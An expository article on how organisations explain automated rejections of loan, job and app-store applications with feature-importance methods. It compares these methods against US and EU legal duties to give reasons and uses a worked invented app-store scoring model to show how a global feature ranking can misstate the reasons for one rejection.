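# Explaining automated rejections to applicants with feature-importance methods

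## What a rejected applicant needs from an explanation

Banks, employers and app stores use classifiers to help decide which applications to accept. A classifier is a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into groups, such as loans that borrowers will repay and loans they will not. When a classifier rejects an application, the organisation often explains the rejection by listing the inputs that weighed most, such as a low income, a short job history or an app's request to read text messages. Methods that rank or weigh a model's inputs this way are called feature-importance methods.

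US lenders have given rejected borrowers short lists of reasons for decades, because credit law requires it. App stores now reject submissions in very large numbers. Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it deployed "advanced AI-powered defenses" and kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off its Google Play store. People and firms are all applicants, whether they ask for a loan, send in a CV or submit an app.

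An accurate list of reasons can still be of little use to the applicant. Its usefulness depends largely on what the applicant wants to do next.

### How a classifier arrives at a rejection

A classifier takes each application as a set of features, which are inputs such as income, the length of the loan or a permission that an app requests. It uses them to compute a score, a number that often estimates how likely some outcome is. The organisation then accepts or rejects the application by comparing the score with a cut-off, called the threshold.

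A letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) has all of these parts. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it to explain why a lender had denied a loan. The letter puts the applicant's credit risk at 70%, against a threshold of 25%, and names the repayment period as the strongest driver of the denial. The applicant had asked for 48 months, while approved applicants had asked for around 18 on average.

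The model learns from data how to score applicants, but people choose the threshold for rejection, and their choice depends on which mistakes they are willing to make. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat this as an ethical choice. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain probability of repayment accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid. A rejection therefore doesn't mean that the applicant is expected to default. If a lender rejects anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 25%, it will reject an applicant with a 30% risk, who has an estimated 70% chance of repaying. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give the opposite case, in which a lender approves someone with a relatively high chance of default because the interest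 rate is high enough to make up for it.

Anyone can follow the arithmetic of a small enough model without a separate explanation, but many models are far too big for that. Mohsen, Karastoyanova and Azzopardi (2022), in *To remove or not remove Mobile Apps?*, trained a model to predict which apps would disappear from Google Play. One version averages the scores of 11 classifiers, each containing 256 or 512 small decision trees. Thousands of trees are too many to read to find out why one app scored badly. The usual solution is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training by probing a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

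The numbers in explanations of this kind can describe either the model as a whole or a single case. Global importance is how much a feature matters to a model across all cases. Mohsen and colleagues ranked their features by how heavily the trees relied on each one, and found the app's age rating, its privacy policy link and the developer's website at the top. An attribution is the share of a single case's score that a method assigns to one feature. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for computing attributions, work on any model. In a credit example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, SHAP attributes a rise of roughly 2.5% in one person's estimated probability of default to the size of that person's loan.

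### What the applicant wants to do with the reasons

A rejected applicant may want to know what drove the decision, learn what to change to succeed next time, or challenge a decision she believes was wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these three aims for explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they considered European data protection law from the standpoint of the person affected.

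Members of the public raise them too. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, report on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, who talked through hypothetical cases such as credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American participant. Another thought that sometimes "there's not a need for an appeal, but there's a need for improvement." (For straightforward decisions, participants often saw no need for an explanation. One gave the example of a ticket for running a red light.)

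Suppose a bank rejects a loan application and gives the reason "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." The phrase comes from a sample form in the US credit rules, which *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) discusses at length. If the statement is true, and the model marked the applicant down mainly because of her income, she knows what drove the decision.

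She doesn't know what to do about it. She can't tell from the sentence whether she would have to earn $1,000 more or $20,000 more, or whether a smaller loan would work instead. More detail about importance would not settle this. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that if the bank told her income and loan amount were the two most important features, she still could not tell whether changing one would be enough, whether she would have to change both, or whether even changing both would fall short.

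The sentence does little more for her if the bank has made a mistake. If a clerk typed $28,000 for an applicant who earns $82,000, the notice would read the same. Wachter and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that a person who learns that low income led to the refusal could contest it on the grounds that the bank's data about her finances is inaccurate or incomplete. That seems right, since she at least knows where to look, but she would have to find the error herself because the notice does not state the figure the bank used.

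A different explanation from Barocas and colleagues reads, "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved." This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the applicant a target by describing a set of input changes that would have produced a different decision. In a fuller version from Wachter and colleagues, the bank says it denied the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. This version also includes the recorded income, so an applicant who earns a different amount can see the error at once.

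Barocas and colleagues see a reason for banks to keep giving statements of the main reasons for a rejection, even though these are vaguer than counterfactual explanations. They think an applicant has a claim to know which features counted most heavily against her, even if she can do nothing about them, and an explanation built around the easiest route to approval may leave those features out. On this view, a statement of the main reasons works like a justification of the decision. It should be judged by whether it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the deciding system did in her case.

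Even a faithful explanation may not satisfy the person who asks why. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people with experience of renting out their homes. Each received a fictional letter in which the city said that an investigation using an AI system had found an illegal holiday let. They then received an information sheet with a simulated SHAP explanation, which listed features with weights, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported the property was anonymous. All 21 wanted to know first why the system had flagged them, and the list did not give them the reason in a form they could use. "Don't give me these numbers," said one, who wanted to hear what he or she had actually failed to do. The case differs from a loan in a way that probably matters, because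 someone accused of illegal letting can expect the city to name a rule and a breach. A borrower with a modest income has broken no rule, and a list of what counted against the application may be all the lender can give.

An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs recourse, which is the ability to obtain acceptance by changing features that can be changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, illustrate this with a job applicant whom a screening model has rejected. If one more internship would have got her an interview, she can look for one. If she would have needed to be three years younger, the explanation is true of the model but she can't act on it. Even when a feature looks easy to change, changing it can affect another feature. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who raises his income by moving to a better-paid job, which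 resets his length of employment. The model also uses length of employment, so he may miss the threshold anyway. A notice can also give a correct reason that the applicant would gain nothing by fixing. In a public housing case in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), the applicant's family assets and real property were each enough for a denial, so fixing only one would not have changed the decision.

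Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong, while recourse means changing one's inputs to qualify. Huang and Grote describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contesting as an attempt to undo a past one. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse also assumes that the decision is valid, while contesting starts from the suspicion that it is not. Advice to earn $5,000 more misleads the applicant whose income was mistyped, because it tells her to solve a problem she does not have.

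Huang and Grote think that a single counterfactual explanation, even a well-chosen one, cannot both give a rejected applicant practical advice and reveal grounds for complaint. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the model would have accepted if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. An employer who tells him only about the experience gives him sound advice but withholds the fact that would let him complain. Features that should play no part in a decision, such as race or age, tend to be ones that people cannot easily change, so explanations chosen to give practical advice will tend to leave them out.

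App developers face the same difficulties with less information. According to Mohsen and colleagues, Google's app removal notices are very generic and give no particular directions for fixing the app. In *Enforcement Process*, its description of how it applies its policies, Google promises developers relevant information about the action and instructions for an appeal. But it also warns that a notice may not mention every violation and makes the developer responsible for finding the rest, so a developer can fix everything in the notice and still have a non-compliant app.

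Pushbullet's *How we became the world's foremost expert on Google Play Store policy* (2022) describes a violation notice that made the topic of the complaint clear enough to the developer but left him to work out what would satisfy the store. The company's app can sync a user's text messages. After an earlier problem with Google, the company reworked its disclosures and privacy policy links, and Google approved the update. About a year later, in July 2021, the company received a violation notice for a small further update. The developer guessed that something was still wrong with the disclosures or the privacy policy, looked through the app, and found a settings screen for text messages that had no link to the policy. He added the link and tried again.

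### A small model of an app store's decision

Real screening systems are too large to work through by hand, and stores do not publish them. An invented model makes it possible to check what each kind of explanation gets right. Imagine an app store that computes a risk score for every app:

score = 10 + 40P + 30S + 25M + 10·S·M

P is 1 if the app's privacy policy is missing, S is 1 if the app asks for SMS access, and M is 1 if the publisher has many low-download apps. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds 10 points only when S and M are both 1, so an SMS request raises the score somewhat more when it comes from a publisher of this kind. The store rejects any app that scores 30 or more. An app with a privacy policy, no SMS request and an ordinary publisher scores 10, and the store accepts it. If the same app had no privacy policy, it would score 50 and the store would reject it.

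The example app has a privacy policy, asks for SMS access and comes from a publisher with many low-download apps, so P = 0, S = 1 and M = 1. Its score is 10 + 0 + 30 + 25 + 10 = 75, and the store rejects it.

The weights are made up, but the features have real counterparts in the work of Mohsen and colleagues. Their model's inputs include whether an app has a privacy policy link, whether it requests any permission in the SMS group, and whether its developer is a "spammer", which they define as someone with more than 50 apps, none with more than a million downloads, and an average of fewer than 10,000 installs. In the version that uses only information available before publication, the privacy policy link and the spammer label were among the three most important features overall. That version uses 37 features. Given one app that later disappeared and one that stayed, it ranks them correctly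 only about 76% of the time.

The developer of the rejected app might want any of the things that the loan applicant wanted. To understand the score of 75, she would need to know how much of it came from the SMS request and how much from her other apps, but there is no obvious way to divide the extra 10 points that the two produce together. To get the app accepted, she would need to know which changes are both possible and sufficient. She could perhaps drop the SMS request in the next update, if the app can work without it, but a long catalogue of unpopular apps is harder to get rid of.

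She might also think that the store is wrong and her app breaks no rule. She cannot check this from the formula, because a score can follow correctly from the features and still be a poor guide to violations. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) shows how this can happen with the data behind the real model, which record whether an app had disappeared from the store but not why. A small game that its developer lost interest in and withdrew gets the same "removed" label as a wallpaper app that Google took down for flooding users with ads. A spam app that nobody has caught yet is labeled "stable".

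Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three methods to look for wrong labels among 870,514 apps, and all three flagged the same 7,598 apps. The flagged apps included healthy-looking ones labeled "removed" and abandoned, spam-like ones labeled "stable". These labels are only suspected to be wrong, since the data contain no verified reason for any removal, and excluding the flagged apps did not improve the model's predictions. Still, a model that learns from such labels may give an app a high score because developers often withdraw apps like it. A faithful explanation would name the features that produced the score, but the developer could accept that explanation and still have good grounds to say that her app had not violated any rules.

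## What the law requires a rejection notice to say

The explanation a rejected applicant can demand depends on what she applied for and where. An American lender must tell her the main reasons for the denial. A European lender must explain how its automated system used her data. An app store in the EU must tell a developer which rule the app broke and the facts behind that finding. A ranked list of features comes close to what the American lender must provide, but it is poorly suited to the app store, because a feature can raise an app's score without breaking any rule.

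### The principal reasons for refusing credit

The most detailed rules on giving reasons come from the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Under section 1691 of the U.S. Code, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and anyone it turns down has a right to a statement of reasons. In OpenJurist's copy of the statute, a statement meets the requirement "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken", where adverse action means a denial or a similar unfavorable decision.

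The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements the act through Regulation B and an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the invented app store were a lender, "your app scored 75 and we reject at 30" would not be enough, and it would have to name the SMS request and the publisher's other apps.

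The reasons must also be faithful to the decision, in that they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it counted, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

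When a lender combines a model with human judgment or fixed rules, as many do, the reasons in the notice must come from the part that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage but a loan officer turns her down, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the model used the same factors. If her score falls into a gray band that triggers an officer's review, and the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. If a past bankruptcy leads to automatic denial, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A lender could therefore compute flawless attributions for its model and still send an unlawful notice, if the rejection came from an officer or a fixed rule.

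The regulation also bars a lender from giving "incomplete application" as the reason for a refusal if the application lacked some information but the lender had enough to decide.

Still, the duty leaves out much that an applicant might want to know. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Section 1002.9 does not require it to state the figure it used, how far she fell short, or what change would lead to approval. The section also sets no number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The bank in the earlier example, whose clerk mistyped the applicant's income, would comply by writing that her income was insufficient, because that is what it considered. According to the Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA, which introduced the duty, the reasons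 should show applicants where their credit status was deficient and give them a chance to rectify mistakes. A phrase as short as "length of residence" only partly serves those purposes.

Regulation B also gives lenders some freedom in choosing the reasons. Its commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. A lender may use either, or any method with substantially similar results, so two lawful notices about the same denial could list different factors.

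A lender may leave the reasons out of the notice and instead tell the applicant that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A business with revenue above $1 million has to make its request in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may give both the notice and the statement of reasons orally.

### Standard phrases and the model's real reasons

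The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms that lenders can use for these notices. One has a checklist of 23 standard reasons, such as "Length of employment" and "No credit file", followed by a space for "other". Such phrases are called reason codes when each one stands for a feature or group of features in a lender's system. A lender that uses the sample forms properly satisfies the duty to give reasons.

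Another sample letter, meant for lenders that use credit scoring, introduces its list with the words "The reasons you did not score well compared with other applicants were" and gives four examples, including "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient bank references". This wording reveals more than a bare checklist because it shows that the reasons depend on a comparison, but it doesn't identify the other applicants.

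A lender that ticks the closest phrase on the form is not using it properly. If the form lacks the right reason, the lender has to add it or write it in under "other". The CFPB gives the example of a lender that counts references from banks and ignores those from finance companies. The lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe something it did not consider. The broader phrase would mislead an applicant with several finance company references, who might seek more of them.

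This matters more as models use features that no standard form anticipated, and the CFPB has addressed the problem in two circulars. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, means that a lender cannot excuse noncompliance by claiming its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders using artificial intelligence may not rely on the checklist when its phrases do not accurately or specifically identify the reasons for a rejection.

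The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, along with a 2024 document on algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, mainly because its policy is now not to issue guidance, and did not question their content or conclusions. The prohibition on ticking the closest phrase is still in Appendix C, and the accuracy requirement is still in the commentary. Section 1002.9 has no exception for models that are hard to interpret. But applicants and their lawyers have lost an explicit statement from the regulator that these rules apply to AI, which they could have quoted to a lender.

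### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change the duty to give reasons for a rejection. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on April 22 and effective on July 21, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special purpose credit programs, which lenders set up for disadvantaged groups. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews major federal rules for Congress, lists the same three subjects. The wording of the comments on reasons in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* stayed the same after the rule took effect.

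The change to disparate impact does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons she is given. Suppose a notice lists "type of occupation", and she finds that the lender's scoring of occupations shuts out far more women than men. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which such a practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate if the lender lacked an adequate justification. In its summary of the new rule, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB states that it removed the test and that ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability. The notice must still state that the law prohibits discrimination, but an applicant who relies on Regulation B would now have to argue that the lender meant to discriminate, and a list of features is weak evidence of intent.

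The courts may still overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, so it remains in force while the parties file their arguments. The last filing is due on January 12, 2027.

A second rule, issued on May 1, 2026, narrowed the data that lenders must report on small-business lending. According to the CFPB, the rule removed the reasons for denials from that data. Small firms keep their right to a statement of reasons, but the reported data will not show which reasons lenders give across the market.

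### Seeing and correcting the data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) deals mainly with the data behind a decision. It covers consumer reports, which companies called consumer reporting agencies compile from records of people's borrowing and payments. If a lender, employer or other organisation turns someone down wholly or partly because of such a report, section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires it to name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that they can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

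Along with the score, the applicant must receive its "key factors", which the U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines as the reasons that adversely affected the particular individual's score, listed in order of their effect on it. The list may include at most four factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. This is the kind of list a feature-importance method produces, a ranking of factors for one person.

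The list of key factors explains the credit score, but the lender may have denied the loan for a different reason. For example, an applicant's score might be low mostly because of late card payments, while the lender refuses the loan because her income is too low. The commentary on Regulation B therefore warns that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the denial. One letter can contain both the key factors and the reasons for denial. The key factors are more likely to be misread because they come with a number and a scale, and an applicant who works through them in order may improve her credit score without addressing the reason she was denied.

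An applicant can also dispute information in her credit report. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681i, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the credit reporting agency must carry out a reasonable reinvestigation free of charge, and it normally has 30 days to record the item's current status or delete it. This helps an applicant whose report shows somebody else's debt, but not one who thinks a single late payment should have counted for less, because the agency need not remove accurate unfavorable information unless it is outdated or can't be verified. These provisions also don't require the lender to reconsider the application after a correction.

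The applicant's rights to see her credit report and dispute errors in it also don't help with the mistyped income. The right to dispute covers information in the reporting agency's file, but the wrong figure is in the bank's own records, so she could read a complete copy of her report and never see the error.

Colorado's AI law addresses errors in the data more directly. The version the state passed in 2024 required a statement of the principal reasons, disclosure of the types and sources of data used, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal. Colorado has since amended the law. The amended version also has rules on disclosing and correcting data, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

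### How the system used the applicant's data

Under European law, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and Article 16 lets her have errors corrected. An applicant whose income was mistyped could therefore find the wrong figure even if the rejection letter did not mention it, but only if she thought to ask for her data.

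Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

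The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

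The court then suggested that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the court allowed but did not require. The suggestion weakens the case for a bare ranking of features, because their order doesn't show how the system used them or what difference another value would have made. However, the court did not rule on ranked lists as such.

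It also limited the use of secrecy as a defense. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

The Austrian case differs from American practice in who has to explain the decision. In the sample letters under Regulation B, the lender states that the reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons. In Austria, the customer sought an explanation from the company that had scored her. The Court of Justice had already held in 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

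Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply where a person takes a real part in the decision. For loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) extends protection to some of these cases. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. Member states had to apply these rules through their national laws from 20 November 2026, so courts have had little time to decide how detailed the explanation must be.

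Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the idea beyond credit. It covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including most that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". These elements are the nearest European equivalent of the American principal reasons, and a ranked list of features could plausibly supply some of them. Explaining the system's role would require other information, such as whether a recruiter looked at the application or only confirmed the score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

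Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the kinds used in lending and hiring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but the article relies on that definition, so when it takes effect in practice depends on the postponement.

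### The rule that an app broke

A company that publishes apps can't use the GDPR to ask why a store rejected one, because the regulation protects the data of individuals. The company's rights come mostly from laws on online platforms. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including app stores, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. The statement must include the facts the store relied on, any use of automated means, and the ways to seek redress. If the store relies on its own terms, it must cite the relevant term and explain why the content violates it.

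The invented app store could not meet this duty with its score. Two features raised the example app's score from 10 to 75. One, the SMS request, might correspond to a rule, since a store can restrict which apps may read text messages, but the store would still have to explain why it doesn't permit this app's use of messages. The other, having many low-download apps, need not break any rule. A store can use such a feature to decide which apps to examine closely, but it must then find a violation to cite in the statement. The law requires reasons that are as precise and specific as reasonably possible and that allow the developer to use her rights of redress effectively. A notice like the one Pushbullet received in 2021, which left the developer to search for the missing link, would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

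The platform-to-business regulation (2019/1150) gives business users an overlapping right. When a platform restricts or suspends a business user's product, Article 4 requires the platform to give a statement of reasons that refers to the specific facts or circumstances behind the decision and the applicable grounds in its terms. The platform must also let the business user clarify the facts through its complaints process. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, largely because it overlaps with newer laws, but the duty remains until a repeal takes effect. Article 4 and the Digital Services Act both apply more clearly to the removal of a published app than to a refusal to publish a new one, since each refers to restricting something that the user already provides or offers.

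The table compares what each regime requires with what a ranked list of features can supply.

| Regime | Required content | Could a ranked list of features satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US credit) | Specific, principal reasons that accurately describe the factors used | Yes, if the list is accurate and comes from the part of the system that rejected the applicant; no ranking needed |
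| FCRA (US decisions based on consumer reports) | Any credit score used, its key factors in order, the agency's name, and the rights to a free report and to dispute it | Only the part about key factors |
| Colorado's amended AI law (from January 1, 2027) | Includes disclosure and correction of data | Not those duties, since a list of features does not show the recorded values |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Probably not alone; a statement of how different data would have changed the result may suffice |
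| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request, a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Probably not alone |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps the main elements, but not the system's role |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The facts, the legal or contractual ground and why it applies, any use of automation, and routes to redress | No |
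| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 4 | The specific facts or circumstances and the applicable ground in the platform's terms | No |

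## Why a ranking of features for the whole model does not explain one rejection

The legal duties to give reasons apply to each applicant individually. The software used to train a classifier usually ranks features by their global importance, and this ranking is the same for everyone. An organisation could easily copy the top few features into each rejection letter, but some applicants would then receive reasons that had nothing to do with their rejection.

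### How to compute global importance

Mohsen and colleagues predicted app removals with boosted trees, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A tree sorts cases through a series of splits, such as whether an app requests SMS access. A feature's importance can be measured by its split count, which is the number of times the trees split on it, or by its gain, which is the total reduction in the model's error from those splits during training. Mohsen and colleagues used XGBoost, and the *Feature importance* page of its manual lists both measures, each as a percentage of the total for all features.

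Split counts and gain can mislead even as descriptions of the whole model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with two small decision trees that predict disease risk. The first predicts a risk of 80 for patients who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second makes the same predictions but adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in the second tree. Yet cough's gain falls from twice that of fever to less than that of fever, and its split count falls from two to one. This happens because both measures favor the feature that comes second in these trees, which is cough in the first tree and fever in the second.

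Permutation importance avoids this problem. It shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. If the error barely changes, the model barely relies on that feature. The method works on any type of model and can use cases the model wasn't trained on.

To compute a feature's mean absolute attribution, the analyst takes its attribution in each case, from SHAP for example, and averages the absolute values over all cases. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that most global attribution methods are averages of this sort. In the example of fever and cough, both this measure and permutation importance correctly rank cough first in the second model.

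All four measures leave out things that a rejected applicant would want to know. A high rank doesn't show whether having a feature helps or hurts. The measures also ignore the applicant's own values, so income has the same importance for someone who earns $28,000 as for someone who earns $82,000. Finally, they don't show which features interact. In the invented app store, the SMS request and the publisher feature together add the extra 10 points. Shuffling either one breaks up the pair, so permutation importance counts the joint effect towards both, while SHAP divides it between them.

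An average also does not separate how strongly a feature matters from how often it matters. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found many medical measurements that had little effect on the predicted risk of death for most people but a very large effect for a few. They conclude that a feature with low global importance can still be extremely important for a particular person.

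### When the top feature plays no part

The invented store shows how much a ranking can differ from the reasons for one rejection. It scores each app as 10 + 40P + 30S + 25M + 10·S·M, where P stands for a missing privacy policy, S for an SMS request and M for a publisher with many low-download apps. Any one of these flags puts an app's score above the threshold of 30.

Suppose that 30% of submitted apps have no privacy policy, 15% request SMS access and 10% come from such a publisher, and that the flags occur independently. The reference input, against which attributions are measured, is an app with no flags. A missing policy adds 40 points to 30% of apps, so its mean contribution is 0.30 × 40 = 12.0. The SMS request contributes an average of 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, plus half of the joint effect. The joint effect adds 10 points to 1.5% of apps, an average of 0.15, so S is about 4.6. Likewise, M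 is 2.5 plus 0.075, or about 2.6. No flag lowers the score, so these figures are also the mean absolute attributions.

Shuffling the values of one feature at a time ranks the features in the same order. A missing policy (P) decides the outcome only for the 76.5% of apps with neither of the other flags. Shuffling P changes its value in 42% of those apps, so about 32% of all decisions change. Shuffling S changes about 16% of decisions, and shuffling M changes about 11%.

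| Feature | Share of apps | Mean contribution to the score | Decisions that change after shuffling | Present in the rejected app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing privacy policy (P) | 30% | 12.0 | 32% | No |
| SMS request (S) | 15% | 4.6 | 16% | Yes |
| Many low-download apps (M) | 10% | 2.6 | 11% | Yes |

The missing privacy policy ranks first by a wide margin, but the rejected app has a privacy policy. The app's score of 75 is 65 points above the starting value, and all 65 come from the other two features. A developer who read the ranking as an explanation would check her privacy policy, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know why the store rejected her app.

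Many other developers would be in her position. The store rejects about 46% of submissions, and about 35% of the rejected apps have a privacy policy. For about 13% of them, the only flag is M, the feature at the bottom of the ranking.

The ranking also depends on which other apps developers submit. If only 5% of apps lacked a privacy policy, the mean contribution of P would fall to 2.0 and P would drop from first place to last. The formula would be the same, and an app with no policy would still score at least 50 and be rejected.

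### The study of apps that vanished from Google Play

Mohsen and colleagues hoped importance scores would help developers fix their apps. Starting in April 2017, they collected the store listings of about two million apps and downloaded the program files of more than half of them. Between December 2018 and June 2019, they checked three times whether each app was still in the store.

They kept only the apps that were present at all three checks or missing from all three. This excluded about 8% of the apps, including any that had disappeared by one check and returned by a later one. Those may be the most useful cases for a developer, since some of their owners may have fixed a problem. The final data covered 870,515 apps, of which 56% had disappeared.

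The researchers trained a 47-feature model for users and a 37-feature version for developers, which leaves out ratings, download numbers and other features that exist only after publication. The developer model has an AUC of 0.762, meaning it ranks about 76% of pairs of apps correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The study calls its importance scores a "byproduct" of XGBoost. A feature scored highly if the trees often used it to make key decisions, which could refer to either split counts or gain. The top three features in the developer model were the privacy policy link, the spammer flag and a content rating of Teen.

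Mohsen and colleagues suggested putting the developer model on a website where developers could check an app before submitting it. The University of Groningen's *Machine learning models identify apps that will likely violate Google Play store* (2022), a news release, presented such an interface as the next step. It also mistakenly reported the AUC as "76.2 percent" accuracy. Accuracy is the share of apps that a model classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues rebuilt the user model, and their results are a better guide to how far a developer could trust a warning. Of the apps that their version predicted would disappear, 77% had done so, so nearly one warning in four was false.

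### What a developer could do with the scores

A developer who saw the top three features would have trouble using any of them to fix the app, even the privacy policy link, which looks the easiest to act on. Mohsen and colleagues write, based on both their models, that including a link is important, but Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found that 76% of the apps that disappeared had one, compared with 55% of those that stayed. This means that about 64% of the apps with a link disappeared, compared with about 40% of those without one. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest that spammers fill in such fields to get through review.

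*Why are Android Apps Removed From Google Play?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that, under Google's policy, apps without a privacy policy have risked lower visibility or removal since March 2017, so the advice to include a link to one is probably sound. The importance score doesn't support that advice, because the score would be just as high if the model counted the link against an app.

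The Teen rating has the same problem, and changing it could do harm. If the rating raises an app's predicted risk, a developer might be tempted to declare the app suitable for everyone even if it isn't. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025) looked for apps whose ratings did not match their content. Of the apps it identified as having malpractices, 45.7% disappeared within nine months, compared with 29.1% of correctly rated apps. This later work comes closer to something a developer could use, because a wrong rating is a specific fault that she can correct and a store can cite as a violation.

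The spammer flag describes the developer's other apps. A developer with 55 unpopular apps could clear it by withdrawing five, since the definition requires more than 50. That would lower her score in the researchers' model, but Google did not choose this cut-off and has no obvious reason to care about it.

SMS permissions are a real example of a rare feature whose importance an average can hide. In the figures from Dobles Montalvan and colleagues, about 4% of the apps that disappeared requested these permissions, compared with under 2% of those that stayed. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the apps that requested them disappeared. But only about 3% of all apps requested them, which limits how much the feature can matter on average, however much it matters to those apps' developers.

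Mohsen and colleagues measured how well their models predicted disappearances, but they did not test whether the scores helped developers revise an app.

### Why the apps disappeared

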